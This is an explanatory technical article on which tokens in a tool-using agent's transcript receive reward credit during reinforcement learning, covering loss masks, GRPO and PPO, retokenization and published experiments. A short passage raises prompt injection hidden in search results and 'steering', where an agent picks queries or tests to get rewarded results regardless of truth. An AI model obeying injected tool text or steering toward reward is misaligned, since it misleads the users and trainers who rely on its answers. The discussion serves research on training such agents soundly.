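# Which tokens a tool-using agent is held responsible for in reinforcement learning

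## How a tool-using agent is trained

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to outside software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a web browser. The model produces only text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To search, the model writes a query in an agreed format. A separate program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. Many developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring function grades the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

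Unlike a chatbot's reply, which the model writes entirely, an agent's transcript contains text from several sources, and the agent often wrote the smaller part. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined trajectories from real users' sessions with several current models, including Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and found that tool output consistently took up the largest share of the accumulated text. When an attempt is graded at the end, the training code therefore needs a rule for which of those tokens the grade should apply to.

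### Policy, harness and trajectory

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *harness* is the software that runs the model, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. In the 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and the Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert describes a present-day LLM as model weights plus tools plus a harness, and remarks that the model can only emit tokens. The harness supplies the instructions and tool descriptions, executes the calls, inserts the results, shortens the text when it grows too long and enforces permissions.

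The choice of harness can greatly affect how much training improves a model. The lecture cites an NVIDIA experiment that trained the same model with the same algorithm on the same tasks through different harnesses. With the Codex harness, which was unfamiliar to the model, its score on SWE-bench Verified (a test of software repair) rose from 3.8 to 26.4. With Qwen Code, which the model could already use well, it rose from 34.6 to 35.2.

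A *trajectory*, or *rollout*, is one complete attempt at a task. *VerlTool* (2025), which describes a framework for training tool-using agents, writes a trajectory as an alternating sequence a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ. The a's are *action tokens*, which the policy samples for its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. The o's are *observation tokens*, which a tool or another part of the environment adds to the transcript.

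A tool call can also change files or database entries outside the transcript, and these are part of the task's state too, as Wolfe points out in *Agentic RL*, an overview of the field. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly models the setting as partially observable, meaning that the agent has only its observations and never the full state of the world. The update to the model still works on single tokens, because the policy assigns probabilities to tokens.

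### One search, 360 tokens

The small example below follows the design of *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

In one example, the harness gives the policy the question "In which year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House win the Pritzker Prize?" and a short instruction on how to reason, search and answer. The policy then samples 40 tokens, which contain a line of reasoning (the architect was Jørn Utzon, and the year is still unknown) and a query wrapped in a pair of agreed markers. When the closing marker appears, the harness stops the generation, extracts the query and sends it to the search engine.

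The search engine returns three passages totaling 300 tokens. The harness encloses them in a second pair of markers and appends them to the transcript. The policy sampled none of these tokens. Generation then resumes with the question, the 40 tokens and the 300 tokens in context, and the policy writes a 20-token answer that gives the year as 2003. It could instead have searched again, up to a fixed number of actions.

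Finally, a scoring function compares the year in the answer with the reference answer and returns 1 if the two strings match and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, a reward based only on the final result. Jin and colleagues gave no separate reward for sensible reasoning, a well-chosen query or even correct formatting.

Of the 360 tokens after the prompt, then, the agent wrote 60. The search engine supplied the other 300, or five in every six.

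### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning is often the second stage of training. The first is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example transcripts, written by people or by a stronger model. For tool use, the lecture by Lambert credits SFT with teaching the format of calls and the selection of tools. The loss to minimise is

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log π(yₜ | all tokens before yₜ)

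where π is the policy's probability for the token yₜ that really stands at position t. The list of m's is the *loss mask*: 1 for tokens that count, 0 for tokens that do not. Every token with a 1 pulls equally hard, and no reward enters the formula. Nor is this stage indispensable. Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning both from instruction-tuned models and from raw base models. The instruction-tuned ones began higher and improved faster, but the two kinds ended at very similar training rewards.

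In reinforcement learning there is no example transcript to copy. The model learns from its own attempts, through the *policy gradient*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, reduces it to one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is everything in the context before the token, and aₜ is the action token the policy sampled. The second factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the model's parameters to make this token more likely in this context. The first factor, Ψₜ, measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

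The raw reward would be a legal choice for Ψₜ but a noisy one. A score of 1 is uninformative on a question the model always gets right and very informative on one it usually fails. Most algorithms therefore use an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition, which is the average return after taking this action in this state, minus the average return from the state over whatever the policy might do there. It also proves that the gradients of log π, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero, so subtracting any quantity fixed before the policy samples the token leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting a good estimate of the expected return therefore changes only the noise.

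*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the most common algorithm for agents by Wolfe's account, gets its estimate of "expected" by brute repetition. The agent attempts the same question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at the Utzon question, two right and two wrong, earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

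For this group the two versions differ only in scale, but they diverge when the results are lopsided. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, standard GRPO gives the one success about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 without the division. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly every attempt got right or nearly every attempt got wrong. The textbook describes this as a bias but adds that a rare success on a hard question may be the kind of signal that deserves more weight. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

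GRPO then gives every action token in an attempt the same advantage, while some other methods, including the one in *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), divide the reward unequally. If the 360-token transcript above is one of the two successes, all 60 tokens that the agent wrote receive +1. The 300 tokens of search results receive nothing, because the policy did not choose them. Jin and colleagues also exclude these tokens from the count when they average over the transcript, so each action token carries 1/60 of the advantage instead of 1/360. The full objective also contains two safeguards: a clip that limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to the penalty too.

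*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, trains a second model, the value function, to estimate the future reward at each token. It uses these estimates to compute a separate advantage for each token. PPO uses more memory than GRPO but does not depend on comparable groups. The developers of GLM-5.2, whom Wolfe quotes, switched to it for long tasks for this reason.

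### Read, target, credit

In training, calling an agent "responsible" for a token in its transcript can refer to three separate facts.

The weakest is that the model *reads* the token, meaning that the token is in the context and the model can use it when computing every later token.

A token can also be a *target*, meaning that its own probability appears in a loss, so training pushes the model toward or away from producing it at that point.

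Finally, a token receives *credit* when its training update is weighted by a value derived from the reward. Only targets can receive credit, but some targets don't. In SFT, every token counted in the loss is a target, but none receives credit because there is no reward. The same would be true of an observation-prediction loss, which trains the model to predict what its tools return.

For the successful attempt at the Utzon question, GRPO with a loss mask gives this picture:

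| Span | Author | Read | Target | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Designer of the task | Yes | No | None |
| Reasoning and query, 40 tokens | Policy | Yes | Yes | +1 each |
| Search results, 300 tokens | Search engine, via the harness | Yes | No | None |
| Answer, 20 tokens | Policy | Yes | Yes | +1 each |

The model can still see the search results described as "masked" in the third row. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on cutting short unpromising attempts, describes the usual computation. After the rollout, the training code runs the whole sequence, including observations, through the policy in a single pass. The policy predicts each token from all the tokens before it. The code then keeps the log-probabilities for action tokens only.

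The sample code in Lambert's *RL Implementation & Practice* does this in a slightly different order, computing a log-probability for every token in the sequence and then applying the mask. Such code computes a log-probability for each of the 300 search-result tokens, but the loss multiplies those values by zero. Li and colleagues describe observation tokens as "kept in the state but masked out" of the token-level training signals.

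What reading means for the next token is visible in the policy gradient itself. The term for the year in the answer is

(+1) · ∇ log π(2003 | question, reasoning and query, search results)

Search results are not training targets, but the policy's token probabilities are conditioned on them. In an invented example, the policy gives the answer 2003 a probability of 0.3 from memory alone and 0.9 once a passage with that year is in the context. If the passage wrongly gave 1993 instead, the same policy might well write 1993. The update raises the probability of answering 2003 when these passages come before the answer, so even a loss that masks every tool-output token trains the model in how to use tool output.

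Jin and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on the same questions with and without a search engine. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, the version without search reached an average exact-match score of 0.276 over seven question-answering datasets. The version with search, which had the retrieved text masked out of its loss throughout training, reached 0.431. Part of that gap must come from learning to write better queries, but a better query helps only through the results it retrieves, and the model never had to predict any of the tokens in those results.

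The reward depends only on the year the agent gives at the end, so it leaves open how the agent learns to treat its tools. If copying from the search results usually earns reward, the agent may come to trust tool output even when it is false, though it is unclear how far. The 300 tokens might also contain a sentence telling the agent to drop the question and do something else, which is known as *prompt injection*. The agent reads that sentence just as it reads the passages, and it is unclear whether keeping the sentence out of the loss makes the agent any less likely to obey it. The 40 tokens in which the agent chose its query also earn credit for whatever the results made possible. Training might therefore teach *steering*, which means choosing queries, commands and tests to get results that bring reward, whether or not those results are true.

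## Why text the agent did not write is left out of the reward-driven loss

In the Utzon example, each of the agent's 60 tokens received the advantage and the search engine's 300 tokens received zero. Developers get this zero without tuning, by using the probability of a trajectory to work out how a change in the model would change the average reward.

### The environment's terms vanish

Let hₖ be everything in the transcript before the agent's k-th turn, aₖ the text of that turn, and oₖ the tool's reply. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is then a product with two kinds of factor:

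P(τ) = π(a₀ | h₀) · T(o₀ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · T(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ)

Here π is the policy's probability of writing the turn, and T is the tool's probability of returning this particular text. T is 1 for a calculator, but a live web search can return many different results, and nobody knows the probability of each.

The average reward is J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ), summed over all possible trajectories. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

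∇J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ)

This is an average over trajectories, so the training code can estimate it from the attempts it has sampled. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = Σ log π(aₖ | hₖ) + Σ log T(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

The gradient is taken with respect to the model's parameters, which appear in every π and in no T. Given the same query, the search engine returns the same passages however the last update changed the model. Every ∇ log T is therefore zero, which leaves

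∇J = average of R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(aₖ | hₖ)

Only action tokens remain in the sum. Replacing R with an advantage reduces the noise and gives the update from the previous section.

This holds even if the tool is nondeterministic and its reply depends on what the agent does. A better query retrieves better passages, and the gradient accounts for that through the query's tokens, which are credited with the reward for whatever the query retrieved. The tool can also have hidden state, such as a database that an earlier call altered, provided the model influences that state only through its actions.

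Mistakes are easy here because each tool token has two probabilities. One is T, the tool's probability of returning it. The other is π(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ), the probability the model assigns to it, which the training code computes anyway and which, unlike T, depends on the model's parameters. Code without a mask uses log π(oₖ) where the derivation has log T(oₖ) and multiplies it by the advantage, which adds a term that is not part of ∇J.

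### What the extra term optimises

Suppose a tool returns page A or page B with probability 0.5 each, whatever the agent does. The attempt earns 1 after page A and 0 after page B. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Let p be the model's predicted probability that the tool will return A, and let the model start out correct, at p = 0.5. On average, an unmasked loss adds this quantity to what training maximises:

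0.5 · (+0.5) · log p + 0.5 · (−0.5) · log(1 − p) = 0.25 · log(p / (1 − p))

The expression log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of A. The added quantity rises by 0.25 for every unit of log-odds, whatever the value of p, so the updates never stop raising p. If each update increases the log-odds by 0.25, the model's prediction for A reaches 0.73 after 4 updates, 0.88 after 8 and 0.98 after 16. The tool still returns A half the time, and the agent's average reward stays at 0.5, because its predictions don't affect which page arrives.

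In this example, the agent's own tokens also get the ±0.5 from luck. The policy sampled those tokens itself, so by the zero-sum result of Shen and colleagues, the effect of luck cancels over many attempts. It does not cancel for tool text, because that text comes from a different distribution.

For the same reason, subtracting the average reward is no longer harmless. At p = 0.9, it increases the push on the log-odds from 0.05, the value with raw rewards of 1 and 0, to 0.25.

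If rewards are never negative, the unmasked loss has a stopping point, but the model's predictions there are still wrong. The probability it assigns to each page is proportional to the tool's true probability of returning that page times the reward that follows. If page B earned 0.5 instead of 0, the model would end up giving A a probability of two thirds. It would learn what tools return in successful attempts, and so overestimate how often they return pages that lead to success.

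Without reward weighting, by contrast, the average of log p over A's and log(1 − p) over B's is highest at p = 0.5, the true probability. The argument for the mask is therefore only an argument against weighting tool text by reward, and it leaves open whether a model should learn to predict tool text in some other way. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to predict tool text during SFT often helped the later reinforcement learning. Such training might also teach an agent to invent results.

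The algebra shows that the extra term points in the wrong direction, but not how much damage it does. In normal use the harness inserts the page, so the model never writes its overconfident prediction there. Any harm to the agent's behaviour must therefore come through the parameters, which the model uses both to predict pages and to choose actions.

### A negative advantage on a true sentence

In one possible failed attempt at the Utzon question, the search engine returns a correct passage that gives 2003 as the year of the prize and also mentions that Utzon won the design competition for the opera house in 1957. The agent answers 1957, and the advantage is −1.

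With the mask, training lowers the probability of answering 1957 after reading this passage. It also lowers the probability of the reasoning and the query, which may have been good. This is a weakness of giving every action token the same advantage. Without the mask, training also lowers the probability of all 300 tokens of the search results, including the sentence with the right year. The model then assigns lower probability to similar true sentences, even though the search worked.

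A negative advantage is useful on an action token because the policy can try a different action next time and get a different reward. Lowering the probability of a true sentence in the search results doesn't change what the search engine returns. The update shifts that probability to other continuations, and the reward gives no evidence that any of them describes the search engine's output more accurately.

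Tool text can also produce unusually large updates. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of log π with respect to the logit of the token that actually appears is 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This gradient is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001, which is about twenty times as large. The policy rarely samples such unlikely tokens itself, but an error message or a random file name may consist largely of them. Consistent with this, *Selective Rollout* reports that leaving out the mask causes large spikes in gradient size when the environment returns unexpected text. A negative advantage makes the problem worse because it lowers p, which moves 1 − p closer to 1.

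PPO and GRPO both clip the policy update, which might seem to limit the problem. For each token, the code computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that collected the batch. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. Jin and colleagues set ε to 0.2.

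In the two-page example, a batch collected at p = 0.5 therefore stops raising p at about 0.6. The next batch starts from 0.6 and can raise it to about 0.72, and the one after that to about 0.86. The clip slows the drift without changing its direction. It also has no effect on the first update on a new batch, when every ratio is exactly 1, so it cannot prevent a spike at that update. Jin and colleagues split batches of 512 attempts into mini-batches of 256. If the code goes through each batch once, half of all updates are first updates, which the clip does not affect.

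### Where else the mask has to apply

A training objective has several parts that run over tokens, and a mask on the policy loss alone does not cover them all.

The probability ratio corrects for slight changes in the policy since it collected the batch. For a whole trajectory, the correct ratio is the new P(τ) divided by the old one. The T factors are the same in both, so they cancel and leave only the probabilities of the agent's tokens. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning for database-querying agents, accordingly applies the mask to both the ratio and the loss.

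In GRPO each token has its own ratio, so removing a tool token from the loss also removes its ratio. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) explains that GSPO uses one ratio for the whole sequence. A tool token left out of the loss can therefore still count in the ratio. If the 300 search-result tokens were included in it, they would affect whether the clip switches off the update for the agent's 60 tokens.

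The mask also has a practical purpose in the database setting, where the tools return rows, column summaries and search hits full of raw database content. According to *ReToolSQL*, an unmasked loss would reward the model for memorising that content. A model that has memorised its training databases may look better than it is on a test that reuses parts of them.

**The KL penalty.** The penalty for drifting from a reference model is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. The same cancellation applies. Since the reference model would face the same tools, the divergence between the two distributions over trajectories is

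average of Σ log [π(aₖ | hₖ) / π_ref(aₖ | hₖ)]

with no tool tokens in it. An unmasked penalty would tie the model to the reference model's predictions of tool text, so tool text would remain a training target even with a mask on the policy loss. This pull is milder than the reward-weighted one and may even oppose it. But it is not the divergence that the formula is supposed to measure, because the usual estimate assumes that the current policy sampled the tokens.

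Some versions of PPO subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. In those versions, the mistake would also affect the agent's own tokens, because the return for a query includes all later penalties. Penalties on 300 tokens of search results would count against the 40 tokens of reasoning and query before them, although the agent wrote none of the penalised text. In the GRPO version, Jin and colleagues instead add the penalty directly to the loss, with a mask and a small coefficient of 0.001.

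Most implementations average the loss over tokens. In the Utzon example, 83 percent of the 360 terms in an unmasked average are for tokens from the search engine. Their share of the gradient may be higher or lower, depending on how well the model predicts them. If an implementation sets those terms to zero but still divides by 360, the length of the tool output still affects the loss.

The length used to normalize the loss matters when attempts at the same question retrieve different amounts of text. Suppose a successful attempt and a failed one each contain 60 agent tokens, but the success has 300 tool tokens and the failure has 940. Their advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing each attempt's summed loss by its 60 agent tokens gives the two attempts equal total weight. Dividing by full length gives the success a weight of 60/360, or 0.17, and the failure 60/1000, or 0.06. The failure then counts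 for about a third as much as the success because its search results were longer.

Published formulas differ in what they divide the loss by. Jin and colleagues divide by the number of tokens the model generated. *Agent models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) masks the tool's replies in its SFT loss but divides by the length of the entire sequence. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also masks tool text, and its printed GRPO formula divides by the combined length of all attempts in the group. Under that formula, a long search result shrinks the update for the whole group without changing the attempts' relative weights. Code can differ from the printed formula, so anyone reproducing these results should check the code.

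### Two training runs without the mask

The best-known experimental evidence is from 2025 and uses models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO for 500 steps, with and without the mask on retrieved text. The agent could take up to four actions per question. The table gives the exact-match scores:

| Dataset | 7B, mask | 7B, no mask | 3B, mask | 3B, no mask |
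|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| MuSiQue | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

The mask helped the 7-billion-parameter model on all seven datasets and raised its average score by about a quarter. Jin and colleagues call the benefit consistent, which is slightly too strong because the 3-billion-parameter model scored a little higher without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, though its scores there were low either way.

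Without masking, the larger model still scored 0.343, compared with 0.276 for the version trained without a search engine. This gain was a bit less than half of the masked version's. Removing the mask lowered scores about as much on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, as on the other five datasets. This is some evidence against the idea that the unmasked model had merely specialised in the passages it saw during training.

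It is hard to say how much of the 0.088 gap is due to the mask, because the comparison gives one score per setting, with no error bars. Other choices changed the average score of the same 7-billion-parameter base model by similar amounts. Switching from PPO to GRPO, with the mask in place, lowered the average to 0.350, and retrieving one passage per search instead of three lowered it to 0.375. Reward also collapsed in the GRPO runs despite the mask, so the mask does not guarantee stability. Still, the unmasked model did worse at both sizes, as the derivation suggests it would.

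Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much more dramatic failure in *Tool-Star*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to combine a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter, first with SFT on about 54,000 examples and then with GRPO. Without the mask in the reinforcement learning stage, the reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there.

Under Dong and colleagues' reward function, only a badly formatted attempt earns −1, whatever its answer. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0, and a correct one earns a positive score, with a bonus of 0.1 if the agent used both search and Python. The collapse therefore means that the model had stopped producing well-formed attempts, and is little evidence of whether it could still find answers. Dong and colleagues call this "strategy hacking", which is an odd name because reward hacking normally means getting a high score in an unintended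 way, and −1 is the lowest score available.

The paper does not establish why the format broke down. Training on tool output, including its markers, may have disturbed the model's use of those markers in its own turns. The evidence for the collapse is a training reward curve, and the table of benchmark ablations does not include the mask.

### The single-tool study that seemed to disagree

Dong and colleagues contrast the collapse they observed with *Agent models*, an earlier study of reinforcement learning with a single tool, in which they say no such hacking occurred. They suggest that feedback from several tools may make training less stable, but the experiments in *Agent models* do not test the same thing.

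Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to answer questions with a search tool. They varied the mask during SFT, which involves no reward. After two SFT stages, the second of which masked the search results, the model averaged 32.0 percent exact matches over six datasets. After a further SFT stage on the same mix of data without the mask, it averaged 31.3 percent. They report no reinforcement learning runs that differ only in the mask.

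| | Jin and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Zhang, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 base, 7B and 3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after SFT | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Tools in training | Search | Search, browser, Python | Search |
| RL algorithm | PPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Score for bad format | No separate score | −1 | A penalty |
| Stage in which the mask varied | RL | RL | SFT |
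| Effect of no mask | 7B average 0.343 instead of 0.431 | Reward fell to −1 | Average 31.3 instead of 32.0 |

*Agent models* used its unmasked SFT stage to teach the model to imitate the search engine, so that it could practise without making real searches. In one reinforcement learning run, the model wrote its own search results for the first 80 of 96 training steps and used the real search engine only for the last 16. During those 80 steps, the "tool output" was text that the policy had sampled. Its probability is therefore a π factor in the derivation, not a T factor, and it belongs in the reward-driven loss, at least if the goal is to do well in the simulated task.

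That run ended at an average of 33.4 percent, and a run that skipped the unmasked SFT stage and used a real search engine throughout ended at 33.9 percent. Both avoided a collapse, but neither shows what happens when reward-weighted training includes text from a real search engine, so the results mostly don't conflict with *Tool-Star*.

This also weakens the case for blaming the number of tools. The experiments of Jin and colleagues and those of Dong and colleagues differed in algorithm, starting model and formatting reward, as well as in tools. Dong and colleagues also set the KL penalty coefficient to zero, so nothing in their loss pulled a drifting model back toward the reference. Any of these differences might explain why one unmasked model got worse and another stopped producing usable output. A cleaner test would train one model with one algorithm and one reward, and vary only the mask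 and the number of tools.

### The mask in 2026

Nobody seems to have published that test, or a direct repeat of the Search-R1 comparison on a 2026 model. Recent papers mostly treat the mask as standard. Ye and colleagues, for example, teach tool use by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and removing them in stages during training. They mask the retrieved text from the start, and their ablation tests the schedule for removing the examples.

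The lack of replications is understandable, because the derivation applies to models of any size or age, and few groups will use computing time to test a loss they have good reason to think is wrong. But the derivation gives only the direction of the error. The measurements of its size come from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A current model may predict tool output far better and work through much longer trajectories, so it could lose either more or less from an unmasked loss.

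## Text whose author is unclear

*T1* (2026) states the rule behind the mask for agents that work in a terminal, which is that a token's mask is 1 if and only if the policy that produced the rollout sampled that token. The rule is easy to apply in the Utzon example, where the search results arrive in one block between markers. It is harder to apply to real transcripts, because software re-encodes the agent's words between turns, harnesses add sentences in the agent's voice, and agents copy text from their tools or make up a tool's reply.

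### The same words in different tokens

A model can usually write the same string using several different sequences of tokens. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it into HAV + ING. Decoding the model's tokens into text loses the original split, so encoding the text again may produce different tokens.

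Most harnesses exchange text rather than tokens with the model. After each turn, the harness receives the decoded text, adds the tool's reply and sends the whole conversation back to be encoded again. If the trainer uses the new encoding, it may compute the loss on tokens the policy never sampled, even though the agent wrote the text they encode.

Suppose the agent's query contains the word "Pritzker", with these invented splits and probabilities:

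| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled by the policy | Pr (0.04) | itzker (0.90) |
| Chosen by the tokenizer | Prit (0.60) | zker (0.95) |

The attempt succeeds and the advantage is +1. The correct update raises the logit of "Pr", with a gradient of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. An update on the re-encoded text instead raises the logit of "Prit", with a gradient of 0.40. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, this makes "Pr", the token the policy actually chose, slightly less likely even though the attempt succeeded.

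The probability ratio can also be wrong. If the code compares the sampler's stored probability for "Pr" with the trainer's probability for "Prit", the ratio is 0.60/0.04 = 15 before any training on the batch. The clip then removes the token from the update if the advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, the clip doesn't limit high ratios, so the token's gradient is multiplied by 15. Code that recomputes both probabilities on the re-encoded text gets a ratio of 1, which hides the mismatch without correcting it.

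The usual remedy is *token-in, token-out*. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) defines it as requiring each turn's prompt to begin with the exact tokens of the previous turn's prompt and response. Under this rule, the training code in the Utzon example keeps a running list of tokens. It appends the 40 tokens of reasoning and query exactly as the policy sampled them, each with a mask of 1. The harness decodes a copy to find the query, then discards it. Only the search results go through the tokenizer, and their 300 tokens are added to the list with a mask of 0. The policy continues from this list, so training uses the same tokens the policy read and wrote.

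An article on Hugging Face, *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), reduces this to the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The method also requires that adding a tool's reply not change the formatting of earlier turns. Of 19 open model families tested for the article, 18 met this condition, and Qwen3 needed a one-line change.

The tokens kept for training must be the ones the model sampled and also the ones it read in later turns. If the model sampled "Pr" and "itzker" in its first turn but the server re-encoded the conversation before the second, the model wrote the second turn after reading "Prit" and "zker". Putting the sampled tokens back into the training sequence corrects the targets in the first turn but gives the second turn a context it never had. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by joining two turns only when their tokens match exactly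 and otherwise starting a new training sample.

Many models write tool calls in JSON, a structured format, and some parsers correct invalid JSON before the harness stores the call. According to vLLM, this hides the model's errors from training. Token-in, token-out keeps the faulty tokens in the loss, but if the repaired call works and the answer is right, those tokens receive a positive advantage. To discourage the error, the harness would have to reject the invalid call, or the reward would have to penalise it.

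*Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training framework, warns that uncorrected mismatches degrade the policy. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the effect of re-encoding by itself. They computed one update on a batch of attempts as sampled and another on the same batch with some tokens split in two. They then compared the distance between these updates with the distance to an update on a different batch. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition, splitting one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch. The shifts also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up during training.

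Ordinary re-encoding changes few tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded attempts from four models, up to 5.2 percent of the attempts changed, but at most 0.08 percent of the tokens did. They also trained models on school mathematics with a tenth of the tokens split, a much larger change. Runs on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, though the 95 percent interval for the average difference in accuracy included zero. Re-encoding alone therefore probably introduces only a small error. These results don't cover reformatted tool calls or deleted reasoning, which can change much longer stretches of text.

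### Sentences the harness writes for the agent

In the Search-R1 algorithm of Jin and colleagues, the model sometimes ends a turn with neither a query nor an answer. The harness then adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues from there. This text is in the first person and appears where the agent's own reasoning would, but a programmer wrote it, and the harness inserts it with probability 1 after such a turn. In the derivation it is a T factor, like a search result, so its mask should be 0.

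The paper's definition of the mask doesn't cover the inserted sentence, because it assigns 1 to tokens the language model generated and 0 to retrieved tokens, and the sentence is neither. Code that masks only the text between the search-result markers would treat the sentence as the agent's, while code that records which tokens the policy sampled would mask it.

If the loss included the sentence "My action is not correct", an attempt that recovered and answered correctly would make the model more likely to write that sentence unprompted, perhaps after a good query. The malformed turn before it stays in the loss because the policy sampled that turn.

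From the masked sentence, the agent can still learn that the harness could not use its last turn.

Harness messages can also remove text. A chat template is the set of rules that turns a conversation into one string, and LMSYS describes templates that delete the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 do this by default. Some harnesses insert "Parse failed" as a user message mid-task, which triggers the deletion. The deleted tokens can still receive credit in the context where the policy wrote them, but the trainer must exclude them from the context when evaluating later turns.

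Sometimes the harness replaces a single sampled token. GLM-4.7 ends its turn with a marker that also indicates whether a user or tool message comes next. If the harness adds the other kind of message, the Miles framework overwrites the sampled marker with one the policy didn't sample and sets the mask at that position to 0.

### Evidence the agent copies

In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search and then copy the relevant parts of the results word for word before answering. They masked the retrieved documents but deliberately trained on the copied evidence. The same sentence can therefore appear twice in a transcript, with a mask of 0 where the search engine supplied it and 1 where the agent repeated it.

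Zhao and colleagues call keeping tokens copied from search results in the loss a "non-mask strategy", but it follows from the rule, because the policy sampled those tokens and could have chosen another passage. Masking any text that matches a search result would remove these choices from the loss.

When an agent copies from tool results, it probably learns mostly what to copy. Once it has begun a sentence from the results, the next words are nearly certain, and a token with probability 0.99 has a logit gradient of only 0.01. The opening words, where the agent chooses between passages, are less certain and produce larger gradients. Copied tokens are trainable even when the text is false or hostile.

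R-Search gives the evidence its own reward. A separate model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tries to answer the question from the copied passages. R-Search adds the overlap between that model's answer and the reference, measured by F1 score, to the agent's score for its own answer and for formatting. A passage that suits the agent's guess but doesn't help the other model therefore earns less.

Removing the evidence step lowered the average F1 score over seven datasets from 52.4 to 49.2 for the smaller model and from 58.6 to 57.2 for the larger one. These runs also dropped the rewards tied to evidence, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from training on the copied tokens. A run that kept the evidence step and its reward but masked the copied tokens in the loss would isolate that effect.

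### Replies from another agent

Sometimes the tool is a language model. In *Agent-as-Tool*, Zhang (2025) trained a planner based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The planner sent its questions to a second agent, run by GPT-4o-mini, which searched the web and returned summaries. Zhang masked these summaries to prevent "reward leakage".

The mask is right here, since GPT-4o-mini sampled the summaries and the planner's training didn't change GPT-4o-mini.

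Zhang also describes replacing the masked replies with padding tokens during training, which could cause trouble. If the planner's later tokens are evaluated with padding in place of the summary, the update trains the planner to answer without the information it had when it answered. Zhang reports an average gain of 2.5 percentage points in exact matches after training, but reports no comparison of ways to treat the summaries.

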